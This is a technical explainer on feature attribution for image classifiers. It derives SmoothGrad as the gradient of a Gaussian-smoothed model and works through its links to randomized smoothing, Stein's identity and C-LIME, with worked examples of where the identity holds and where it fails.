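# SmoothGrad as the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model, and its link to randomized smoothing

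## Gradient explanations, SmoothGrad and randomized smoothing

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class it can recognise. A feature-attribution method tries to explain one of those scores by giving every input feature (for an image, every pixel or colour value) a number meant to express how much it mattered. Together these numbers form an attribution map, which researchers usually display as a heatmap. SmoothGrad, which five researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is a feature-attribution method that makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and averages their attribution maps. Randomized smoothing, which researchers developed in 2018 and 2019, also adds random noise to many copies of the picture, but it averages the classifier's outputs. It is used for security, because the averaged classifier's decision provably stays the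 same under any tampering up to a certain size.

The base model f is the trained network being explained, treated as a function that maps an input x with d features to a single real-valued score. The score can be a logit, which is the raw number the network computes for a class, or a probability. The softmax, a final step, converts the logits of all classes into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. Some of the guarantees for smoothing depend on whether the score is bounded like a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, or unbounded like a logit.

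### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that expansion are the partial derivatives of f at the image. The saliency map is the vector of these derivatives, the gradient ∇f(x). Its i-th entry is the rate at which the score changes as feature i alone increases. One backward pass computes all d entries. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels at each pixel.

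They used the logit rather than the class probability. In the section on generating images that maximise a class score, they explain that a class's probability can also rise because other classes' scores fall, which would draw the optimisation away from the class in question. The maps contained information about where objects are. The team used them to place bounding boxes, with a network trained only on image labels, and reached a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning entry, which was trained on the localisation task itself, had an error of 29.9%.

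However, a derivative only measures how f changes very close to x. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still receive a gradient near zero if f is flat around x. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) has a derivative of zero at x = 2, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This is the saturation problem, and averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood does not solve it.

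The more visible defect is grain. Bright pixels gather loosely around the object, but many others are scattered over the picture in no pattern that a person can make out. The usual explanation starts from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z and was standard in image networks of the 2010s. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and f is linear inside each one, so the gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border. For a one-dimensional example, let f(x) be x plus a zigzag that rises and falls by 0.02 every 0.004 units. Then f(x) stays within 0.02 of x, but its slope alternates between 11 and −9, so the slope at any one point is a poor guide to the overall trend, which has a slope of 1.

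Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found this kind of behaviour in a real network. They chose one pixel of one image, drew a single noise vector with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved in a straight line from the image to its noisy copy. A person cannot tell the two endpoints apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly. The team plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient, so the fluctuations were not negligible relative to the rest of the gradient. The result covers only one pixel of one image along one random direction, and Smilkov and colleagues offered their explanation of the noise as a conjecture.

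Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied untrained ReLU networks with random weights. The gradient at an input is a sum over the paths whose units are all active. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, so the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2ᴸ for L layers, or about 0.001 at ten layers, and the gradient of a 24-layer network plotted along a line of inputs looks like white noise. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, slow the decay to roughly 1/√L when the network also normalises and rescales its layers. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on explaining weather forecasts, attributes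 noisy gradient maps to this effect. This goes further than the theorem supports, since the theorem covers untrained networks and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease during training.

It is also not settled that the grain is noise. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to rule this out. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random values, and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its saliency maps were nonzero on the patch, which carries no information about the class. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, and blamed irrelevant features that the ReLUs don't filter out. But a nonzero derivative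 does mean that the score responds to the patch, so the maps described the network correctly even though the patch is irrelevant to the task.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) lean toward the view that the grain in saliency maps is truthful, because they think it reflects the network's reliance on fine detail in its input. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends, and on average the saliency maps grew grainier as the bend approached that of a ReLU.

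The ReLU explanation also fits current networks less well than those of 2017. Vision transformers use GELU, a smooth activation, by default, as Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the design norm. A smooth activation removes the jumps in the gradient but does not by itself make the gradient steady. With its corners rounded off, the zigzag above still has a slope that swings between 11 and −9.

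### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is unreliable, a local average of gradients may do better. An exact average over a neighbourhood in thousands of dimensions is out of reach, so Smilkov and colleagues approximated it by sampling:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
2. Draw n independent noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, in which every coordinate is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
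3. Compute the saliency map ∇f(x + εᵢ) at each noisy copy of the input.
4. Average the n maps: SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ).

The procedure needs no change to the network and no retraining, and it costs n backward passes where the plain saliency map costs one.

Implementations differ in whether they average signed or absolute derivatives. The 2017 formula averages signed derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues treated taking absolute values as a display choice, useful for ImageNet photographs because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background give derivatives of opposite sign. Sarpong and Commey first write SmoothGrad as an average of absolute derivatives, then warn that this differs from the signed average. In the zigzag example, the signed average is 1, which is the true trend, and the average of absolute values is 10. The mathematical results about SmoothGrad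 concern the signed version.

The 2017 experiments used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and a small network for handwritten digits. Noise of 10 to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values seemed to best balance the sharpness of the map with the structure of the original image, though the best level varied by image. The maps changed little beyond 50 samples. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain saliency maps and those of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image. The advantage was largest for objects on a uniform background.

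They made all of these judgements by eye. With no ground truth for what a map should show, they looked for highlights that fell on the object and for maps that differed between two objects in the same picture. This is a weak test because a map can look convincing to a person and still misdescribe the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses noise of 5 to 20% and about 50 samples, partly because of the 2017 recommendations.

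To motivate SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues plotted gradient fluctuations that occur within noise of standard deviation 0.01, which nobody can see. On pixel values that span one unit, the noise they recommend is ten to twenty times as large and plainly visible. At those settings, SmoothGrad averages gradients over images that a person would call different from the original, so it can remove meaningful variation along with meaningless fluctuations.

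Smilkov and colleagues described SmoothGrad as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Their paper does not mention a smoothed model. It comes closest when it suggests that future work might train systems to have smoother class score functions.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing addresses a different problem, which is that an adversary can often make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. Stronger attacks defeated many proposed defences, so researchers began looking for defences they could prove robust.

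The technique replaces the base classifier by an average over noisy inputs, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, set out its two forms. Soft smoothing averages the scores themselves. With ε again Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed model is

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where E denotes the average over the noise. Applied to each class probability in turn, this gives a soft smoothed classifier, which picks the class with the highest average. Hard smoothing first reduces each noisy copy to a vote for its top class, and then picks the class with the most votes. The two can disagree. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three noisy copies give A the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. A wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.43, so soft smoothing picks B.

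The best-known guarantee is for hard smoothing and comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let p be the probability that the base classifier votes for the winning class under the noise, and suppose p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is Euclidean (the square root of the summed squared changes), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the bell curve to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an adversary with that budget could change a single value by 0.64, or a hundred values by 0.064 each, without changing the decision.

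In their proof, Cohen and colleagues consider all base classifiers that vote for the winning class with probability p around x. They show that the one that loses the most votes when an adversary shifts the input by δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its vote share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, and this stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. In the example, a shift of length 0.3 could cut the share from 0.9 to 0.75 at worst. The proof holds for any network architecture, and no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

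The formula still holds with more than two classes, because one can group all the losing classes together. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compare it with a version that also uses the runner-up's probability, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The second radius is never smaller, and it can be positive even when the winner has less than half the votes. For example, shares of 0.45 and 0.2 at σ = 0.5 give a radius of 0.18, while the two-class formula gives no positive radius. The second version requires more complicated statistics, because one must bound several probabilities at once.

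Computing p exactly for a neural network is infeasible, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p. Their procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius, and it abstains if the bound does not exceed one half. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image. They also trained the base network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may classify noisy ones poorly. SmoothGrad users typically take 50 samples without retraining the network. Kaur and colleagues state the same kind of certificate for soft smoothing, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. It requires outputs between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to logits.

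These certificates apply only to the predicted class. An attribution attack is a small change to the input that substantially alters the attribution map without changing the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced the idea in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They give the example of a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the highlighted region moved, the doctor could choose the wrong place even though the diagnosis stayed the same.

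SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over Gaussian noise, and randomized smoothing averages its outputs over the same noise. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output, so SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed model. Cohen and colleagues cite SmoothGrad in one sentence of their related work section, as an observation about interpretable saliency maps, and do not connect it to randomized smoothing.

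## Why averaging gradients over noise differentiates a smoothed model

SmoothGrad takes derivatives and then averages them, whereas the gradient of the smoothed model is the derivative of an average. With finitely many noise vectors, the order makes no difference because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If ε₁, …, εₙ stay fixed, SmoothGrad(x) is exactly the gradient of (1/n) Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ). But the smoothed model f_σ averages over all possible noise vectors, so it is an integral, and a derivative can be moved inside an integral only under certain conditions, which some classifiers violate.

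Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, stated the result for SmoothGrad as their Proposition 1:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x).

The left side is expected SmoothGrad, the limit of SmoothGrad as n grows. On the right, f_σ averages f over the noise, which is the same as convolving f with a Gaussian. The identity also applies outside explanations. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (Suh, Pang and Tedrake, 2021) proved it for robot planning, where gradients change abruptly when a robot touches an object.

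### Passing the derivative through the average

Suh and colleagues give the shorter proof in one line, directly from the definition of a derivative. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

1. The i-th partial derivative of f_σ at x is the limit, as h shrinks to zero, of E[(f(x + ε + h·eᵢ) − f(x + ε))/h].
2. For a fixed ε, the quotient inside the average tends to the i-th partial derivative of f at x + ε, unless x + ε lies exactly on a kink. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on the borders between its linear regions. These borders have no volume, so Gaussian noise lands on one with probability zero.
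3. Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between how far the output moves and how far the input moves. Then the quotient never exceeds L in size, whatever h and ε are.
4. The dominated convergence theorem says that a limit may pass inside an average when one bound holds throughout. The limit in step 1 is therefore the average of the limits in step 2, which is expected SmoothGrad.

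Step 3 would fail if f had a jump, because a fixed change in output divided by an ever smaller h grows without bound. The argument doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian. Suh and colleagues state the result for any symmetric noise density, and Wang and colleagues also use it with noise drawn uniformly from a region around x.

### Moving the derivative onto the Gaussian

The other proof does use the Gaussian, and it produces a formula that contains no gradients of f. Let φ_σ be the density of the noise. Then f_σ(x) is the integral of f(x + u)φ_σ(u) over all u, and the substitution z = x + u turns this into

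f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) φ_σ(z − x) dz.

Now x appears only inside the Gaussian, which is smooth whatever f looks like. Its gradient with respect to x is φ_σ(z − x) times (z − x)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and writing ε for z − x again gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ².

Because the noise has mean zero, E[ε f(x + ε)] is the covariance between the noise and the score. The formula holds even if f has jumps, provided f doesn't grow so fast that the average diverges. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) extends this to any noise with a differentiable density, which makes the smoothed function differentiable even where f is not. Uniform noise over a ball lacks such a density, and smoothing a discontinuous f with it may not make it differentiable.

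Integration by parts, one coordinate at a time, connects the covariance to SmoothGrad. The factor (zᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² times the Gaussian is minus the Gaussian's derivative with respect to zᵢ. Integration by parts moves that derivative over to f, and the boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian falls to zero far from x. The result is Stein's identity:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = Cov(ε, f(x + ε)) / σ².

Wang and colleagues prove their proposition this way, using a version of Stein's lemma from Lin, Khan and Schmidt's *Stein's Lemma for the Reparameterization Trick with Exponential Family Mixtures* (2019). As a check, f(x) = x² gives the smoothed model x² + σ², which has slope 2x. The average of 2(x + ε) is also 2x, and E[ε(x + ε)²]/σ² = 2xσ²/σ² = 2x.

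By Stein's identity, SmoothGrad's entry for feature i measures the covariance between the score and the noise added to that feature, which is how strongly the score tends to rise when the noise raises the feature. One can estimate this covariance from the model's outputs, without a backward pass. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used it to match SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a linear fit to noisy samples.

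If the score is the same at x + u and x − u for every u, the contributions to the covariance cancel and every entry is zero, however strongly the score varies around x. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, consider this a defect, because an attribution should reflect a feature's total contribution. The plain gradient has the same defect. For example, the slope of x² at zero is zero with or without smoothing.

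Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, also describe SmoothGrad as a convolution, but of the gradient rather than of f. By the identity, both descriptions give the same map. They criticize the use of Gaussian noise because it can push pixel values outside their allowed range. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs with σ at 20% of the range, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside it, and every photograph had some. The smoothed model therefore averages f partly over inputs that are not valid images. The identity still holds, since a network computes a score for any list of numbers, but the average includes scores the network was not trained to produce.

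Their remedy, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise level to the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer limit, divided by about 2.24. A mid-grey pixel then gets noise of 22% of the range and a black pixel gets none. For any single image, the result is still the gradient of a model smoothed with a fixed noise level per pixel. But the noise levels change from image to image, so AdaptGrad does not compute the gradient of the same smoothed model for every image.

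### Ripples

The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line with a ripple that resembles the earlier zigzag. Its slope, 1 + 5 cos(50x), varies between −4 and 6.

To smooth the ripple, expand sin(k(x + ε)) as sin(kx)cos(kε) + cos(kx)sin(kε). The average of sin(kε) is zero by symmetry, and the average of cos(kε) under Gaussian noise is exp(−k²σ²/2). Smoothing therefore keeps the ripple's frequency k and position and multiplies its height by that factor. The straight line is unaffected. For k = 50:

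| σ | Factor on the ripple | Slope of the smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | −2.03 to 4.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 1.00 |

The ripple repeats every 0.126 units, and noise with a standard deviation of 40% of that wavelength reduces the swing in slope from 5 to 0.22. Suh and colleagues use a similar function, x² + 0.1 sin(20x), to show why smoothing helps robot planners. The function has many local minima where an optimiser could get stuck, but smoothing it with σ above roughly 0.12 leaves only one.

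In many dimensions, one can write a well-behaved f as a sum of waves. Smoothing multiplies each wave by exp(−‖k‖²σ²/2), where the vector k holds the wave's frequency along each feature. Differentiation instead multiplies each wave's height by its frequency, so a ripple too small to matter for the score can dominate the saliency map. The product of the frequency and the damping factor is largest at a frequency of 1/σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the combination as a band-pass filter, which weakens both the slowest and the fastest variations. σ therefore determines which scale of variation the map emphasises, and maps at different noise levels can contradict each other. At x = π/50, for example, the rippled line has a slope of −4 without smoothing and 0.78 with σ = 0.05, and both values are correct because they are gradients of different functions.

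### Kinks

A single ReLU unit shows what smoothing does to a kink. Let f(x) = max(0, w·x). Its gradient is w where w·x is positive and zero where it is negative. Adding noise to x shifts w·x by w·ε, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The average gradient is therefore w times the probability that the unit is active:

∇f_σ(x) = w · Φ(w·x / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. The quantity w·x/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the border where the unit switches on, counted as negative on the inactive side. On the border the smoothed gradient is half of w. At a distance σ it is 0.84w on the active side and 0.16w on the inactive side, and at 2σ it is already 0.98w and 0.02w. The sudden switch has become a ramp a few σ wide, close in shape to the one that a softplus unit produces.

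For a network with one hidden layer, the formula extends to a weighted sum over units, because differentiation and averaging are both linear. It does not extend to deeper networks, because later units receive inputs that have passed through earlier ReLUs and are no longer Gaussian. Replacing each unit with its smoothed version therefore does not give f_σ. SmoothGrad can still estimate the gradient of f_σ by sampling, which requires no formula for individual units.

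### Jumps

Now let f be a step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Every noisy copy of the input gives a slope of zero, so SmoothGrad is zero for any number of samples. The smoothed model, however, is the probability that x + ε is positive, Φ(x/σ), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope at x = 0 is 0.399/σ, or about 8 for σ = 0.05.

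For a finite number n of noise vectors, the average of the shifted steps is a staircase with n steps, each of height 1/n. As n grows, the staircase approaches the smooth curve Φ(x/σ). But it stays flat between its steps, so its gradient there remains zero and does not converge to the gradient of the curve.

Suh and colleagues prove that this happens at any jump. If f jumps by c at some point, the averaged gradient omits c times the noise density at that point. The covariance formula avoids this error because it uses only values of f. For the step at x = 0, E[ε f(x + ε)] is 0.399σ, and dividing by σ² gives the correct slope of 0.399/σ. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (2022) compares the two methods on a ReLU and a step. Averaging gradients is correct only for the ReLU, while the estimate from function values is correct for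 both but usually has higher variance.

A blank map would alert the user to a problem, but the error is harder to notice when a function combines jumps with continuous variation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) considers the sum of a stepwise function and a continuous one, and notes that its derivative equals that of the continuous part almost everywhere. Averaged gradients would then look plausible but leave out the jumps. For x plus a step of height 5, SmoothGrad gives 1 everywhere, while the smoothed model with σ = 0.05 has a slope of about 41 at the step.

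Some statements of Stein's identity leave out this restriction. The version in the appendix of Agarwal and colleagues requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The step function meets both requirements, but the identity fails for it because the covariance is positive and the average slope is zero. Lin and colleagues give a condition that works, which is that the function must be continuous and, along almost every line parallel to a coordinate axis, its change between two points must equal the integral of its derivative. This rules out jumps and also the Cantor function, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Any function that is Lipschitz in the neighbourhood of every point satisfies the condition, but the identity also requires its averages to be finite.

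ReLU networks qualify, with or without a final softmax. So do networks with smooth activations such as GELU, as long as their gradients grow more slowly than the Gaussian decays. Decision trees and random forests do not qualify, because their output is constant between splits and jumps at each split, so SmoothGrad would be blank for them. Networks that round their internal values have the same problem.

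The identity also fails for hard votes. A vote for the top class is a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Averaging these gradients therefore gives zero, even though the share of votes under noise is a smooth function with a useful gradient. The identity thus links SmoothGrad to soft smoothing, not to the hard smoothing that Cohen and colleagues certify.

### The series in higher derivatives

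*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), by Seo and colleagues, approaches SmoothGrad through a Taylor series instead. Expand the gradient at x + ε in powers of ε and average term by term. Odd powers of the noise average to zero, and even powers leave multiples of σ², σ⁴ and so on. In one dimension the result is

E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

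With many features, the terms also include mixed derivatives. For f(x) = x³, the series stops after two terms and gives 3x² + 3σ². At x = 0, the saliency map is zero, but SmoothGrad is 3σ², which is positive because the function is increasing on both sides of 0.

SmoothGrad's series consists of the original gradient plus higher derivatives, which are usually rougher still, but these terms can cancel to give a smooth sum. Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth therefore doesn't follow from the roughness of the terms. For the rippled line, each further pair of derivatives multiplies the ripple by −k², so the terms alternate in sign and sum to exactly the original ripple times exp(−k²σ²/2). With k = 50 and σ = 0.05, the first correction alone would change the slope at x = 0 from 6 to −9.6, but the full series gives 1.22.

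More seriously, the series assumes that the score has derivatives of every order. The logit of a ReLU network is linear inside each region, so all its higher derivatives are zero at almost every input. Every correction term is then zero, and the series would imply that SmoothGrad equals the plain saliency map. This is wrong for the single ReLU unit, where at a distance σ from the border on the active side, the saliency map is w and SmoothGrad is 0.84w. The derivatives at x depend only on the linear piece around x, but SmoothGrad also averages gradients from across the border. A softmax would make the higher derivatives nonzero, but they would still depend only on that linear piece.

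The same paper analyses VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the analysis shows that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher derivatives. ReLU units are again an exception, because the variance of entry i is wᵢ²Φ(1 − Φ), with Φ evaluated as in the smoothed gradient. This variance reaches wᵢ²/4 at the border, although every higher derivative is zero on both sides of the border.

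### Variants without the identity

The identity needs the average of the signed, unaltered gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* defines SmoothGrad more broadly, as the average of any explanation method over noisy inputs, and software often processes each map before averaging. Most such processing breaks the identity. The rippled line with σ = 0.05, whose overall trend is 1, shows by how much:

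| Quantity averaged over the noise | Result, depending on x |
|---|---|
| Slope | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| Absolute value of the slope | 3.2 to 3.3 |
| Square of the slope | 13.1 to 13.9 |
| Slope divided by its own size | 0.07 to 0.18 |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the absolute version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging is harmless because it discards only the signs of ∇f_σ. The order also matters for scaling. Dividing each map by its norm or largest entry before averaging makes steep and nearly flat samples count equally, and in the example the trend nearly disappears. Dividing the finished average by a constant changes only the units. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping extreme values at about the 99th percentile so that a few pixels do not leave the rest of the heatmap black. Capping is also harmless only after averaging.

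Squaring each gradient before averaging gives SmoothGrad-Squared. Since the average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. In the example, the variance accounts for 12.5 of the 13.5, so the result mostly measures the ripple that SmoothGrad removes. In their spectral analysis, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a formula in which noise also filters high frequencies out of the averaged squares. The rippled line is a counterexample, because its averaged squared gradient stays near 13.5 however large σ becomes.

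*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tests attribution methods by removing the pixels they rank highest and retraining the network. Plain SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map, and sometimes worse. The best variants were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which far outperformed a random ranking, but the smoothed-model theory doesn't apply to them.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, so that each entry resembles a contribution to the score. Multiplying the SmoothGrad map by the clean input x gives gradient times input for f_σ. Multiplying each gradient by its own noisy input before averaging adds an extra term for feature i, equal to σ² times the second derivative of f_σ with respect to that feature. For f(x) = x², the first calculation gives 2x² and the second gives 2x² + 2σ².

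The identity does not apply to guided backpropagation, even without noise. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes derivatives backwards through the ReLUs, so its maps are generally not gradients of f. For example, if a network computes max(0, x) in two separate units and subtracts one from the other, its output is always zero, but guided backpropagation keeps the positive path, drops the negative one, and gives 1 for every positive x. Smilkov and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad and found the maps more coherent, but those maps are not the gradient of a smoothed classifier. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, also averages over Gaussian noise, but it averages a linear map extracted from the network instead of the raw gradient. The result is still a convolution, but of that linear map and not of the classifier's score.

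### Which function the noise smooths

Even with signed gradients, f_σ depends on which score is smoothed. The softmax is not linear, so averaging logits and then applying the softmax gives different probabilities from averaging the probabilities directly. The gradients also weight the noisy copies differently. With two classes and probability p for the class of interest, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. A noisy copy with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with p = 0.9975 gets about 0.0025, a hundred times less. SmoothGrad on probabilities therefore depends mainly on the noisy copies near the decision boundary, whereas SmoothGrad on logits weights all copies equally.

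Kaur and colleagues faced this choice when showing that smoothed classifiers have gradients that look meaningful to people. Changing an image to raise the average logit produced more convincing pictures of the target class than raising the logarithm of the average probability. The gradient of the average logit was also easier to estimate, because the mean of a few sampled gradients is unbiased. They knew of no unbiased estimate for the gradient of the logarithm of an average. The choice also matters for randomized smoothing because the soft-smoothing certificate does not apply to logits, so users who explain a logit are differentiating a function that the certificate does not cover.

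The word "smoothing" can also suggest blurring a picture, which is a different operation. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours in the same photograph, whereas SmoothGrad adds noise to every pixel independently, so each noisy copy is grainier than the original. Wang and colleagues remark that the convolution reduces to Gaussian blur if the input has only two dimensions. This refers to a model with two input numbers, whose score could be plotted as a picture over the plane, and smoothing would blur that plot. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input numbers, so the convolution runs over a space with that many dimensions, in which each point is a whole photograph.

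A linear model shows the difference between these operations. If f(x) = w·x, then f_σ = f, and SmoothGrad returns w for every σ, even if w is a checkerboard of alternating signs. Blurring the input before applying f, or blurring the saliency map afterwards, would wash out the checkerboard. SmoothGrad damps frequencies in how the score varies with the pixel values, and Mehrpanah and colleagues caution that these are not the spatial frequencies of image processing. The identity doesn't guarantee that neighbouring pixels receive similar values. SmoothGrad maps of photographs do look less grainy, but this is an observation about trained networks.

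## The same explanation from a linear fit to noisy samples

Stein's identity expresses the average gradient as a covariance divided by a variance. The slope of a least-squares regression line has the same form, so fitting a linear model to the scores at noisy inputs should give the same answer as averaging the gradients there. Agarwal and colleagues proved this, which connects SmoothGrad to LIME, a widely used method that explains a model using only its outputs.

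### LIME and C-LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input. It describes the input by the presence or absence of features that a person can understand, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels (super-pixels) in a photograph. It makes many copies of the input, removes a random subset of these features from each (in a photograph, by greying out patches), and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear model with at most K features to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as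 "Posting" and "Host".

C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME, keeps the linear fit and drops most of the rest:

1. Draw noisy copies x + ε of the input, where ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. If every feature gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, then Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Record the score f(x + ε) of each copy.
3. Fit the linear model b + w·ε to the scores by ordinary least squares, with every copy counting equally.
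4. Report the slopes w as the attribution map.

### The least-squares slope

With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses b and w to minimise

E[(f(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²].

This is a quadratic function of b and w, so its minimum lies where the derivatives are zero. The derivative with respect to b gives b = E[f(x + ε)], because the noise has mean zero. The derivative with respect to w gives

E[ε f(x + ε)] − b E[ε] − E[εεᵀ] w = 0.

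The middle term vanishes, E[εεᵀ] is the covariance matrix Σ, and E[ε f(x + ε)] is the covariance between the noisy input a = x + ε and its score. Provided Σ is invertible, the solution is

w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

For Σ = σ²I, this is the covariance divided by σ², which equals expected SmoothGrad by Stein's identity. The identity also has a version for general Σ, so Agarwal and colleagues could state their Theorem 1 for noise that is correlated or differs in size between features.

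The intercept b is the smoothed model's score f_σ(x), and the slopes are its gradient, so the best linear fit to f around x is the tangent to f_σ at x. Inputs are measured from x here, so the slopes would be correct even without an intercept. If inputs were measured from the origin instead, the fit would need one. For example, suppose the score is 5 everywhere, x = 1 and σ = 0.1. The correct slope is 0, but a line forced through the origin would have a slope of about 4.95.

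For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the plain gradient is zero and SmoothGrad is 3σ². C-LIME computes the covariance of ε and ε³, which is E[ε⁴] = 3σ⁴, and divides it by σ², which also gives 3σ². With σ = 0.5, both are 0.75.

A regression also measures how well its line fits. The variance of ε³ is 15σ⁶ and the fitted line accounts for 9σ⁶ of it, so it explains 60% of the score's variance at any noise level. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating this kind of fit and showing it to the user. SmoothGrad gives the same slope but doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the slope misses.

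### Where the match fails

The derivation of w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)) did not assume Gaussian noise, but Stein's identity, which equates w with the averaged gradient, does. With other noise, the two generally differ. For x³ at zero, the averaged gradient is 3σ² for any symmetric noise with variance σ². The least-squares slope depends on the noise's fourth moment, so it is 1.8σ² for uniform noise and 6σ² for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

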